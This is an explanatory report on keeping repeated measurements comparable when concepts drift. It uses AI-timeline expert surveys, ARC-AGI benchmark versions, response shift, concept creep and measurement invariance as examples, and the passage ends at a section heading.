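# Keeping repeated measurements comparable when the concept being measured changes meaning

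## What a trend assumes about the thing being measured

A trend joins measurements from different dates into one series. Governments track public trust this way, and health researchers track depression, usually by asking a population the same questions every year or two. The series is meaningful only if each measurement captures the same attribute on the same scale. If a word changes meaning or a test gets harder, that condition can fail without any visible sign in the numbers. Most of the tools for dealing with this problem come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with building and checking tests, and much of the practical experience comes from long-running social surveys.

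In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and their collaborators asked people who publish at leading AI venues when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning roughly that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the year by which respondents collectively saw a 50% chance of this: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The forecast moved only one year earlier over the six years between the first two surveys, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months. ChatGPT came out in those fourteen months, so respondents may well have changed their minds. But the researchers also drew their 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, and someone who has spent a year using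 a chatbot may picture something different on reading "every task".

The other case is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series called ARC-AGI, which tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) recounts the history. In the 2019 version, the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The 2025 version kept the grids but required more steps, so people need about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. The 2026 version uses small interactive games with no instructions. A leading technique in the foundation's 2024 competition scored 53.5% on the first version, and the 2025 winners scored 24% on the second. Nobody concluded from the lower score that AI had become worse at reasoning. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry had reached 91.25% on the second version by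 December 2026. The foundation wants to measure the gap between current AI and human-level intelligence, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". That is a sensible aim for a benchmark, but it makes the scores awkward to use as a time series.

### The vocabulary

The *construct* is the attribute that the makers of a survey or test want to measure, such as reasoning ability or political trust. Nobody observes it directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) borrows the term for AI from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who formalized the question of whether a test measures its construct. The *instrument* is everything that produces the score: the questions or tasks, the instructions, the scoring rules and the setting. An *item* is one question or task, and a *wave* is one round of a repeated survey or test. The *latent level* is the unobserved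 amount of the construct that a score is supposed to reflect, such as how much a person trusts parliament in a given year.

Tests that share a name may not measure the same construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) singles out "reasoning" as the kind of abstract ability for which the validity question matters most. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, across 56 benchmarks, model rankings on two tests with the same label agreed no better than rankings on tests with different labels. Either some "reasoning" tests do not measure reasoning, or their makers mean different things by the word. The same doubt applies to successive versions of one test. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced every task in an older reasoning benchmark with a harder one chosen to probe a similar ability, but the shared name does not show how similar the abilities are.

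### What goes into a score

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes out an AI system's benchmark score as a function of the system's latent ability, the benchmark version, the prompting method, the computing budget and the judge, plus error. A version that also covers surveys of people needs one more ingredient, the respondent's understanding of the question:

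score = f(latent level, instrument, conditions of testing, understanding) + error

or, for wave t,

Yₜ = f(θₜ, Iₜ, Cₜ, Uₜ) + eₜ

A test's setting is part of the instrument under the definition above, but it has a separate term here, C, because it often changes while the questions stay the same.

Now subtract the first wave from the second. Adding and subtracting f(θ₂, I₁, C₁, U₁), the score that the second wave's latent level would have produced under the first wave's arrangements, splits the difference into parts:

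Y₂ − Y₁ = [f(θ₂, I₁, C₁, U₁) − f(θ₁, I₁, C₁, U₁)] + [f(θ₂, I₂, C₂, U₂) − f(θ₂, I₁, C₁, U₁)] + (e₂ − e₁)

The first bracket is the change a reader of the trend wants to know, which is the change in the attribute that the original yardstick would have shown. The second is the effect on the score of changes in instrument, conditions and understanding. If all three stayed constant, the second bracket is zero. Otherwise somebody has to estimate it from outside information and subtract it, because two scores give only one difference, which is the sum of two unknowns. A bigger sample reduces random error and so makes the estimate of that sum more precise, but it doesn't help separate the two parts.

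Each of those terms can change a score enough to matter. Scoring rules, for example, are part of the instrument. The original analysis of the 2016 expert survey averaged the respondents' probability curves and got a forecast of 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) used the median of the curves' parameters from the same answers and got 2058. That three-year difference is larger than the whole change between the 2016 and 2022 waves.

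The ARC-AGI-3 results of autumn 2026 show how much a score can depend on test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model reached 99.9% with a different adapter, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when OpenAI switched on two settings, one that let the model retain its earlier reasoning and one that condensed its long history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Someone who plotted Astra's 62.7% in one month and its 99.9% in the next would show rapid progress for a model that had not changed.

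People's understanding of the questions is the hardest of the three to keep constant. *Mental health of the adult population in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of studies, treats a change over time as well founded only if the sample design, survey mode and outcome measure were identical. A study can meet these requirements, which cover the instrument and the conditions, even though people have begun to read the questions differently. *Time and gender measurement invariance in the modified Calderon depression scale* notes that a rising depression score may come from a change in how people perceive their symptoms. Researchers seldom check for such changes. Two of the 17 studies in one meta-analysis of depression over time had tested whether the scale worked the same way in each wave, and none of the 20 studies in a review of young people's symptoms had.

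### Two models of an item

To say anything more exact, f needs a shape. The simplest choice is a straight line, which suits rating scales:

score = intercept + loading × latent level + error

The intercept is the expected score when the latent level is zero, and the loading is how many points the score rises when the latent level rises by one. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque, 2026) fits such a model to questionnaires on stress, exhaustion and mood that Flemish teachers filled in three times.

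Suppose an item on trust in parliament runs from 0 to 10, with an intercept of 2 and a loading of 0.8. A population with an average latent level of 5 then has an average score of 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.0. In the next wave the average score is 6.5. Trust may have risen to a latent level of 5.625. Trust could also still be at 5 while the intercept has risen to 2.5, perhaps because "trust" now sounds like a weaker commitment and people are readier to say they have it. Or the loading could have risen from 0.8 to 0.9, which also gives 6.5. With one item and one average per wave, we can't distinguish these explanations. The two changes in the item have different effects at lower levels of trust. At a latent level of 2, the higher intercept adds 0.5 to the expected score, while the higher loading adds only 0.2. A change in the intercept is more misleading because it shifts everyone's expected score equally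 and so looks like a general change in the attribute. This is why Van de Velde and colleagues require equal intercepts before they compare averages across waves.

A straight line makes no sense for a task that a test-taker either solves or fails, since it would eventually predict probabilities above 1. The usual replacement is an S-shaped curve, the two-parameter logistic model, which *Neural Network Copulas for Generating Synthetic Test Data Preserving Psychometric Properties* sets out in its standard form:

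P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the latent level, b is the item's *difficulty* (the level at which the chance of success is 50%), and a is its *discrimination*, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises around b. The expression inside the exponential is linear in θ. As *A modified expectation–maximization algorithm for accelerated item response theory model estimation* notes, a(θ − b) equals aθ + c with c = −ab, so discrimination corresponds to the loading and difficulty is part of the intercept.

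On an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, a system at θ = 0 succeeds 18% of the time, a system at θ = 1 succeeds 50% of the time, and a system at θ = 2 succeeds 82% of the time. Going from θ = 4 to θ = 5 is an equally large gain in ability, but it raises the success rate only from 98.9% to 99.8%. At that point the test is saturated, meaning it is too easy to separate the systems that take it. Suppose its makers replace the item with one that has the same a but b = 3. The system at θ = 2 then drops from 82% to 18%, and it would have to reach θ = 4 to score 82% again. The same score on the two versions would therefore represent abilities two units apart.

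The formula depends only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b), so adding 2 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. Results from two separate tests therefore cannot show whether the systems got better or the items got easier unless the tests have something in common.

A change in difficulty is also easier to correct for than a change in the abilities being tested. The logistic model assumes that a single latent trait drives the answers. The step from the first ARC-AGI version to the second may fit that assumption, since the second kept the same grids and required longer chains of reasoning. But in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation describes the third version as the first major change of format since 2019 and lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities that the new games require. A system could be excellent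 at inferring rules from grids and poor at exploring. No adjustment to b would put its scores on the second and third versions on one scale, because they would reflect different mixtures of abilities.

### Who is answering

All of this treats θ as belonging to the same people in every wave. In a *panel* it does, because researchers go back to the same respondents. In *repeated cross-sections* they draw a new sample each time, so the data show how the population's average moved but not whether any individual changed. *Association between friend gatherings and leisure-time exercise among Chinese adults*, which pools nine waves of China's General Social Survey, rules out claims about change within a person for this reason.

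When each survey uses new respondents, a change in the mix of people can look like a change in opinion. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. A sample with equal numbers of each would give a simple average of 52 years. If the next sample were 70% Asian-educated, the average would be 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 74 = 43.2 years, nearly nine years sooner, even though neither group had changed its forecast.

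When the groups are known, researchers can split the change in an overall average into two parts. The first is the change within each group, weighted by the group's average share of the sample. The second is the change in each group's share, weighted by the group's average answer. *Contextualizing Trends in Television Viewing and Computer Use Among U.S. Children* uses a decomposition of this sort to separate changes within birth cohorts from the replacement of older cohorts by younger ones.

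A changed mix of respondents probably explains little of the thirteen-year drop in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the four added venues with those from the original two, and their forecasts differed by about three months. Respondents educated in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else, but even going from a sample with none of them to a sample of only them would move the average by 11 years. Unrecorded differences remain possible, as in any survey with a response rate of 15% to 17%.

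A panel surveys the same people each time, which avoids differences caused by new respondents but creates other problems. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used both a panel and a new cross-section. Among newly contacted researchers the 50% date was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 sample. Among people who answered in both years, it moved from 2062 to 2076. The panel is weak evidence that the stable cross-section hid a shift, because it had only 49 usable pairs from 352 original respondents and its change was not statistically significant. The two groups also aren't directly comparable, because the new respondents received a less demanding definition, which should have made their date earlier. People who drop out of a panel may differ from those who stay, and repeated questioning can change how people answer, an effect called panel conditioning. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, in which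 some Austrian respondents answered as many as 23 waves, lists carelessness and more extreme attitudes among the possible results.

### Beliefs about a target, and the target itself

Of the two opening cases, the benchmark measures machines, while the forecasting survey measures what people believe about them. The latent level in the survey is an expectation, and respondents have to interpret for themselves what they are being asked to expect. Their answers can therefore drift as their understanding of the question changes, even if its wording stays the same. A researcher who once took "every task" to include plumbing and now thinks mainly of desk work will give an earlier date without having changed any view about either kind of work.

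Surveying the same people repeatedly does not stop them from changing what they mean by a term. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on 264 experts and practised forecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. New respondents cannot explain that rise, but a change in what the experts count as a technology of the century could. The organisers removed part of this problem in a separate question on artificial general intelligence by comparing machines with human professionals as they performed in 2025, so the human standard cannot rise as workers adopt better tools.

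A benchmark score does not depend on what anyone takes "reasoning" to mean. If the tasks and conditions stay fixed, the scores remain comparable as scores on those tasks. Drift occurs when the makers replace tasks, or when the public's idea of reasoning changes and the old label no longer fits. The rough counterpart to the respondent's understanding is the way a system reaches its answers. The foundation's own paper argues that recent models have probably trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, citing a Gemini model that used the benchmark's own numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. If so, a given score on the 2019 tasks now requires less on-the-spot reasoning than it did in 2019.

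Some questions combine the two kinds of measurement. The same panel forecast a figure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figure is the length of software task, in expert working time, that the best model completes with 80% success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model. A forecast like this leaves little to the respondent's interpretation and anyone can check it later, but it depends on how METR measures. If METR revises its tasks between two waves of the survey, the forecasts from those waves will concern different quantities, even if the question is worded the same way.

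## Ways a concept can change between two measurements

If an employee rates her manager higher this year than last year, the manager may have improved, the employee may have become more lenient, or she may now take the question to be about something else. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished these cases in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs* (1976). They worked in organization development, which tries to improve how workplaces run and often judges its programmes by giving staff the same questionnaire before and after.

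*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines alpha, beta and gamma change. *Gamma change* occurs when respondents redefine the thing they are rating. *Beta change* occurs when they understand it as before but apply a different standard, so that behaviour that used to get a 2 now gets a 3. *Alpha change* is the difference in ratings that remains once researchers have ruled out the other two, and only it reflects a change in the level of the thing being rated.

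Their example of gamma change is a change in what "peer leadership" means to an employee. Before a training course, she might take the phrase to mean chairing meetings, and afterwards, helping colleagues with their problems. Subtracting her first rating from her second would then be meaningless. If the course was meant to give everyone the same idea of peer leadership, though, the gamma change is the result its organisers wanted.

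Beta change can take more than one form. Suppose the rating that a piece of behaviour gets now depends on the rating it would have got before:

new rating = a + b × old rating

If b is 1 and a is not 0, the whole scale has moved. With a = 1, every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 becomes a 3, so everybody seems to improve by a point. If b is not 1, the distances between the points have changed. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a 2 stays a 2 but a 4 becomes a 5, so only people who already had good ratings seem to improve. These are the intercept and loading shifts from the previous section, caused here by a change in the respondent's own standard.

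*Construct drift*, a change over time in what people take a concept to mean or include, is gamma change across a whole population. It is a more serious problem than beta change, which researchers can in principle correct by estimating a and b, because no calculation can convert a rating of one thing into a rating of another.

### The same rating for four reasons

Health researchers ran into this problem with patients who adapt to an illness. Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, describe a *response shift* as a change in a patient's internal standards, values or idea of what quality of life is. These changes are usually called recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization, respectively.

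A hypothetical patient rates her quality of life from 0 to 10, and her answer is a weighted average of three things. Her physical function is 4 with a weight of 0.5, her comfort is 5 with a weight of 0.3, and her family life is 8 with a weight of 0.2, so her rating is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.1. Six months later she answers 6.1. Any of the following changes would produce that rating.

| What happened | New rating | 1976 term | Response-shift term |
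|---|---|---|---|
| Her physical function improved from 4 to 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.1 | Alpha | None (her health changed) |
| Her function is the same, but she now compares herself with other patients and calls it a 6 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.1 | Beta | Recalibration |
| Family now matters more to her and physical function less | 0.25 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.45 × 8 = 6.1 | Closest to gamma | Reprioritization |
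| She now includes a sense of purpose, which she puts at 9 and gives a quarter of the weight | 0.75 × 5.1 + 0.25 × 9 ≈ 6.1 | Gamma | Reconceptualization |

A doctor who saw only the overall ratings might credit the treatment in all four cases. Asking about each component separately would reveal the new weights, since the component scores would be unchanged while the total rose. It would not reveal recalibration, which requires a measure that does not depend on the patient's judgement, such as how far she can walk in six minutes.

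The 1976 scheme does not list reprioritization separately. Reprioritization differs from reconceptualization by degree, because a component whose weight shrinks to zero has dropped out of the concept.

Whether any of this counts as an error depends on what the hospital wants to measure. The 6.1 may be exactly right as a measure of how the patient experiences her life, and her adaptation is a welcome part of that result, but it is misleading as a measure of whether a drug restored her ability to walk.

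### What happens when examples become rare

The patient had a reason to change her standard, but *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that standards also change in people who have no such reason and are trying to keep them constant.

In one experiment, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% from dot 351 onwards. By the end, the second group was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had changed little.

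Four more dot experiments tested the effect under different conditions. It persisted when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once. When blue dots became more common, people's idea of blue narrowed instead. In the third experiment, the researchers asked some participants to respond the same way if they saw a dot again, and offered some of those a chance at $10 for being among the five most consistent. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect, but adding the money reduced it somewhat. The coefficient for the difference from the stable group was 21.98 with no instruction, 27.84 with the instruction alone and 15.34 with the instruction and the money.

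The researchers then tested harder concepts than colour. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, drawn from a continuum of 60 that ran from unthreatening to threatening, and reduced the share from the threatening half on the same schedule. Participants began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged unthreatening. In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals, which other people had already rated. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

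One explanation is that people judge a thing partly by its rank among the things they have recently seen. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe range-frequency theory, in which a judgement combines an item's position between the extremes with its rank. For example, suppose position and rank have equal weight, and a dot is exactly halfway between purple and blue. When half the dots are blue, its position and rank are both 0.5, so its judged blueness is 0.5. When only 6% are blue, the same dot is bluer than 94% of the dots the participant sees, so its judged blueness rises to (0.5 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72 even though its colour hasn't changed.

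This would cause trouble for any survey that tracks a problem that is improving. If serious workplace conflict declines and employees respond by counting milder disputes as serious, the reported rate can stay flat despite a real improvement. But judging dots in one session is very different from living through two decades of social change, and the effect depends on circumstances. Albrecht and Spektor cite work in which it appeared for judgements of women's body size but not men's. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online with 51 people and, in one condition, told them after each answer whether they had been right. With feedback, the effect reversed, and people called fewer dots blue when blue became rare. Without feedback, the original effect appeared again.

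Opinion surveys resemble the version without feedback, because nobody tells a respondent that she used "threat" more narrowly two years ago. The result suggests that feedback can push standards too far the other way in tasks with a right answer, such as sorting news reports by a written definition of violence. Lyu and colleagues think people without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms.

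### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam made the best-known claim about concepts expanding outside the laboratory. In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice, have come to cover far more than they used to. A concept grows *horizontally* when it takes in new kinds of things and *vertically* when it takes in milder cases.

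The concept of bullying has expanded both horizontally and vertically. According to *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021), researchers in the 1970s used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. It later came to include aggression between adults at work, shunning and online abuse (horizontal creep), as well as acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted an equal (vertical creep). Horizontal creep is gamma change, while vertical creep works much like beta change in a survey that asks "Have you been bullied?", since a milder experience is now enough for a yes.

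Haslam and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is the decline of violence and adversity in the West. They note that "racism" began to include subtler forms of prejudice as violent bigotry declined. That resembles what happened with the dots. But other explanations also fit the history, including a general rise in concern about harm, and there is no control group in which bigotry stayed constant.

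The evidence is better for some parts of the theory than for others. Haslam and colleagues cite a study of about 800,000 psychology article abstracts from 1970 to 2018, which found that some of the concepts had broadened. "Addiction", for instance, appeared less often with substances and more often with behaviour such as gaming. The evidence for the vertical form is weaker. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) describes the results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma as mixed.

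Researchers test for vertical creep by measuring a term's severity, meaning how negative and emotionally intense the words around it are. They expect a diluted term to appear among milder words. In psychology abstracts, the severity of "trauma" declined as expected. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao and colleagues looked for the same decline in "anxiety" and "depression" but found a rise. In *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025) analyzed the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "depression" rose, while that of "anxiety" and "trauma" did not change significantly.

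Pisl and colleagues also found a reason for the rise. Writers used "depression" more often for the illness and less often for the weather or the economy, and passages about mental health are grimmer. After adjusting for how closely each passage concerned mental health, they found that the trend over time was no longer significant. The average moved because the mix of uses changed, just as a changed mix of respondents can move an average in the changed-sample problem from the previous section.

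Haslam and colleagues report a check with a stronger design, a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual, from the third (1980) to the fifth (2013). Because the people were the same, any difference had to come from the criteria. The meta-analysis found no general loosening, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded. The claim that concepts of harm are inflating is therefore too broad to justify adjusting a series. Each concept needs its own evidence, and newspapers and manuals provide at best indirect evidence of what a survey respondent has in mind.

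Some philosophers doubt that the expansion matters much for communication. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, argues that speakers can always be more specific. Someone who worries that "harassment" has become vague can say "harassment at work" or describe what happened. In Kitsik's view, the real dispute is over which problems get a community's attention and money. Kitsik seems right about conversation, but a respondent ticking a box cannot add "in the older sense", and the analyst cannot ask which sense the respondent meant.

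### "Human-level" and "reasoning"

People have used each of the two AI terms in this report's opening cases for different things at different dates, and often at the same date. Neither term is a concept of harm, and neither has simply widened in meaning.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. (Minsky later disputed the quotation.) That standard is based on an ordinary person and includes manual work. The 2016 expert survey instead used a standard of *every task*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, a near-synonym in much public debate, as systems that outperform humans at *most* economically valuable work. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about machines that do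 more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks and proposes a scale on which a "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system matches at least the 90th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

These definitions differ in whose performance counts, how much human work a machine must cover, and whether physical work is included. Suppose machines could do 95% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker, and the remaining 5% were delicate manual tasks. Human-level AI would have arrived under the 2019 definition but not the 2016 one. If the machines were only slightly better than the median worker, they would also fall short of the "expert" level, even on desk work.

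Changing the unit of work can also change the answer. The expert surveys also asked when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation*. In the 2023 wave, the 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although one would expect similar dates because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Someone who joined a forecast about tasks to a later one about occupations, because both seemed to be about human-level AI, could therefore report a change of decades even if the experts' views had not changed.

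The meaning of "reasoning" has changed more, because the word has come to describe a different sort of thing. In 1956 it meant formal inference. The Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, and every step had to follow from earlier ones by a stated rule. By 2021 "reasoning" meant whatever was needed to solve problems like those in GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school-level word problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released that year. Each problem takes between two and eight steps, but scoring depended on the final answer, so a model could get credit for a flawed argument.

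*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) then showed that a model did far better on these problems when the prompt contained examples with the intermediate steps written out. A large Google model went from about 18% to about 57% without further training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before answering, and "reasoning model" soon became the standard label for such systems.

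"Reasoning" refers to a standard for good arguments in the 1956 sense, a class of problems in the 2021 sense, and a way of producing answers in the 2024 sense. The Logic Theorist was once the standard example of machine reasoning, but it is not a reasoning model in today's sense. A system that solves a five-step word problem at once, with no visible working, reasons in the 2021 sense but not in the 2024 sense. Anyone making a chart titled "AI reasoning, 1956 to 2026" would need to specify which sense it tracked.

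Benchmark makers could prevent some of this confusion by clearly defining what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 expert reviewers. Most of the papers gave some definition of what they measured, but for about half of the benchmarks the concept was vague or its definition was contested. If the first version of a benchmark doesn't clearly define its concept, nobody can show that the second version changed the definition.

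### Saturation and leakage are different problems

A benchmark can become saturated and stop being informative without any drift in its tasks or the concept it measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of how readily models produce toxic text. By 2023 its scores no longer distinguished several versions of GPT, but researchers continued to use it widely beyond 2024.

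*Leakage*, which AI researchers usually call contamination, occurs when test items or their answers get into an AI model's training data. In the logistic model of the previous section, a leaked item becomes easier for that AI model at the same ability, and items that did not leak are unaffected. A benchmark can also go out of date when changes in the world make its answer key wrong.

Average scores alone do not show whether newer models are more capable or the test has leaked. The same paper compares 66 models from before November 2023 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 72 models from after June 2024 on MMLU-Pro, which its makers designed to be harder. The newer models tended to score higher despite taking the harder test, and either explanation fits that result.

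New items can help distinguish saturation from leakage. If a test is saturated, harder items of the same kind will show differences between systems again. If it has leaked, models that had seen the old items will score lower on new ones of equal difficulty. Neither experiment detects drift in the label, because the items can still work as intended after the public's idea of reasoning has changed. Detecting that drift requires comparing definitions. One problem can also lead to another. Test makers who respond to saturation with harder tasks may end up testing a different ability, which causes drift.

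### When a new definition changes the subject

A concept can change because people deliberately improve it. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the deliberate replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one *explication*. The new concept should resemble the old one, have exact rules of use, be fruitful, meaning that it supports general laws, and be as simple as those aims allow. It can resemble the old concept less if that makes it more fruitful. For example, people once called whales fish because whales live in water. Zoologists replaced that concept of fish with a narrower one that excludes whales, because animals in the narrower group have much more in common.

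In a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's work, P. F. Strawson objected to replacing ordinary concepts with exact ones. He argued, roughly, that philosophical questions arise from concepts people use in ordinary life, and that because an exact replacement is meant to work differently, results about it don't answer those questions. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for many purposes, but that special purposes call for special tools.

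Carnap's reply defends zoology well, but it is less useful for a time series. A zoologist can drop the old concept and carry on with the new one. Someone who asks whether fish have declined since 1900 needs the catch from 1900, and can't answer the question with even a perfect modern census of fish if the old records include whales.

Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, examines more recent replies. The philosopher Herman Cappelen defends the view that a *topic* can survive a change of meaning, and Belleri reconstructs the argument like this:

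1. One person says "Serena is strong" and is comparing her with tennis players. Another says it and is comparing her with celebrities. They mean different things by "strong", yet a third person can correctly report that both said Serena is strong.
2. If that report is correct, they said the same thing.
3. If they said the same thing, they were speaking on the same topic.
4. So a topic can stay the same while the meaning of a key word differs.

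Belleri objects that a report that two statements agree is weak evidence that they share a topic. Suppose United Nations documents and American government documents both state that a prisoner was tortured. The UN definition requires severe suffering, inflicted to get information or to punish. The American one requires pain at the level of death, organ failure or lasting impairment. If the prisoner's organs failed, both statements are true and, in a loose sense, agree. A journalist who cares about the difference can just as correctly report that they don't agree, because a prisoner with less severe injuries would count as tortured under only the UN definition. How similar two statements are depends on how much precision the purpose requires, so a critic of any revised concept can deny that the topic is the same.

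Another reply is that a concept stays the same as long as it keeps its function. Sally Haslanger argues that "family" now covers more kinds of household but still serves to keep track of how people organise domestic life. Belleri answers that one can also describe the older function more narrowly, as keeping track of domestic life within heterosexual marriage, in which case the function has changed.

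Belleri proposes that inquirers choose at the start between a *conservative* approach, which does not allow the meaning of the key terms to change, and a *progressive* one, which does. Only someone who chose the conservative approach can then be fairly accused of changing the subject. This proposal suits repeated measurement well. A trend compares amounts of one thing, so its reader will assume the conservative approach unless the people running it have said otherwise, as ARC Prize did when it called its target a moving one.

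The conservative approach still needs a rule for deciding when a revision changes the concept too much for the series to continue. That rule can be based on the difference between beta and gamma change. Researchers can score the same set of cases under both definitions. If both put the cases in the same order, old scores can be converted into new ones and the series can continue with an adjustment; otherwise, no sensible conversion exists.

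Suppose firm A had 10 incidents of repeated, intentional bullying last year and 5 incidents that were neither repeated nor intentional, while firm B had 6 of the first kind and 30 of the second. A has the bigger problem under the 1970s definition, by 10 to 6, but B does under the broad definition, which counts both kinds, by 36 to 15. A conversion from the old scale to the new would have to turn 10 into 15 and 6 into 36, so a higher old score would become a lower new one. The broad count may well be the better measure of what people suffer at work, but it belongs in a new series with its own name.

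The cases must include some on which the definitions could disagree. A prisoner with organ failure, for example, would make the two definitions of torture look identical. The check also needs repeating. If employers eliminated repeated bullying but left the rest alone, two counts that used to rise and fall together would no longer do so. A few reversals between near-equal cases are tolerable, but a series should end when the reversals could change the answer to the question it is meant to answer, such as whether bullying went up.

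No fixed adjustment can convert forecasts of human-level AI under the 2019 definition, which requires machines to do almost all tasks, into forecasts under the 2016 definition, which requires all tasks. One forecaster might expect machines to do almost all tasks by 2040 and the last few by 2041. Another might expect almost all tasks by 2035 but the last few, which involve delicate manual work, only by 2085. The second forecaster gives the earlier date under the 2019 definition and the later date under the 2016 definition.

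## Testing whether a scale still measures the same thing

Checking whether two definitions rank cases the same way requires cases scored under both. Surveys seldom have these, because nobody can answer a question today with the understanding they had ten years ago. But many surveys include several questions about the same construct. If one question changes meaning, its scores should no longer relate to the other scores as they did before, and psychologists have developed a family of tests based on this idea.

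### What measurement invariance means

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses a definition that goes back to Mellenbergh in 1989. In this report's notation, it is

F(y | θ, v) = F(y | θ)

Here F is the distribution of scores y, θ is the latent level, and v is the group a person belongs to or, in a trend, the wave. Under measurement invariance, people with the same latent level of trust in government, say level 5, have the same distribution of answers in 2010 and 2020. A weaker version requires only that the average and variability of scores at each latent level match. For a trend in averages, it is essential that the same latent level gives the same expected score in every wave.

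Invariance between two groups does not guarantee invariance between subgroups within them. Meredith notes that a test could work the same way for men and women but differently for older and younger people of the same sex.

Nobody can apply the definition directly, because nobody observes θ. Researchers instead fit the straight-line model from the first section to several items at once:

yᵢₜ = τᵢₜ + λᵢₜθₜ + eᵢₜ

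For item i in wave t, τ is the intercept, λ is the loading and e is the error. Confirmatory factor analysis estimates the loadings from the covariances between items. If the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance of items 1 and 2 is λ₁λ₂ × Var(θ). Setting Var(θ) to 1 in the first wave fixes the unit, and the three covariances among three items can then be used to calculate their three loadings.

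### The four levels

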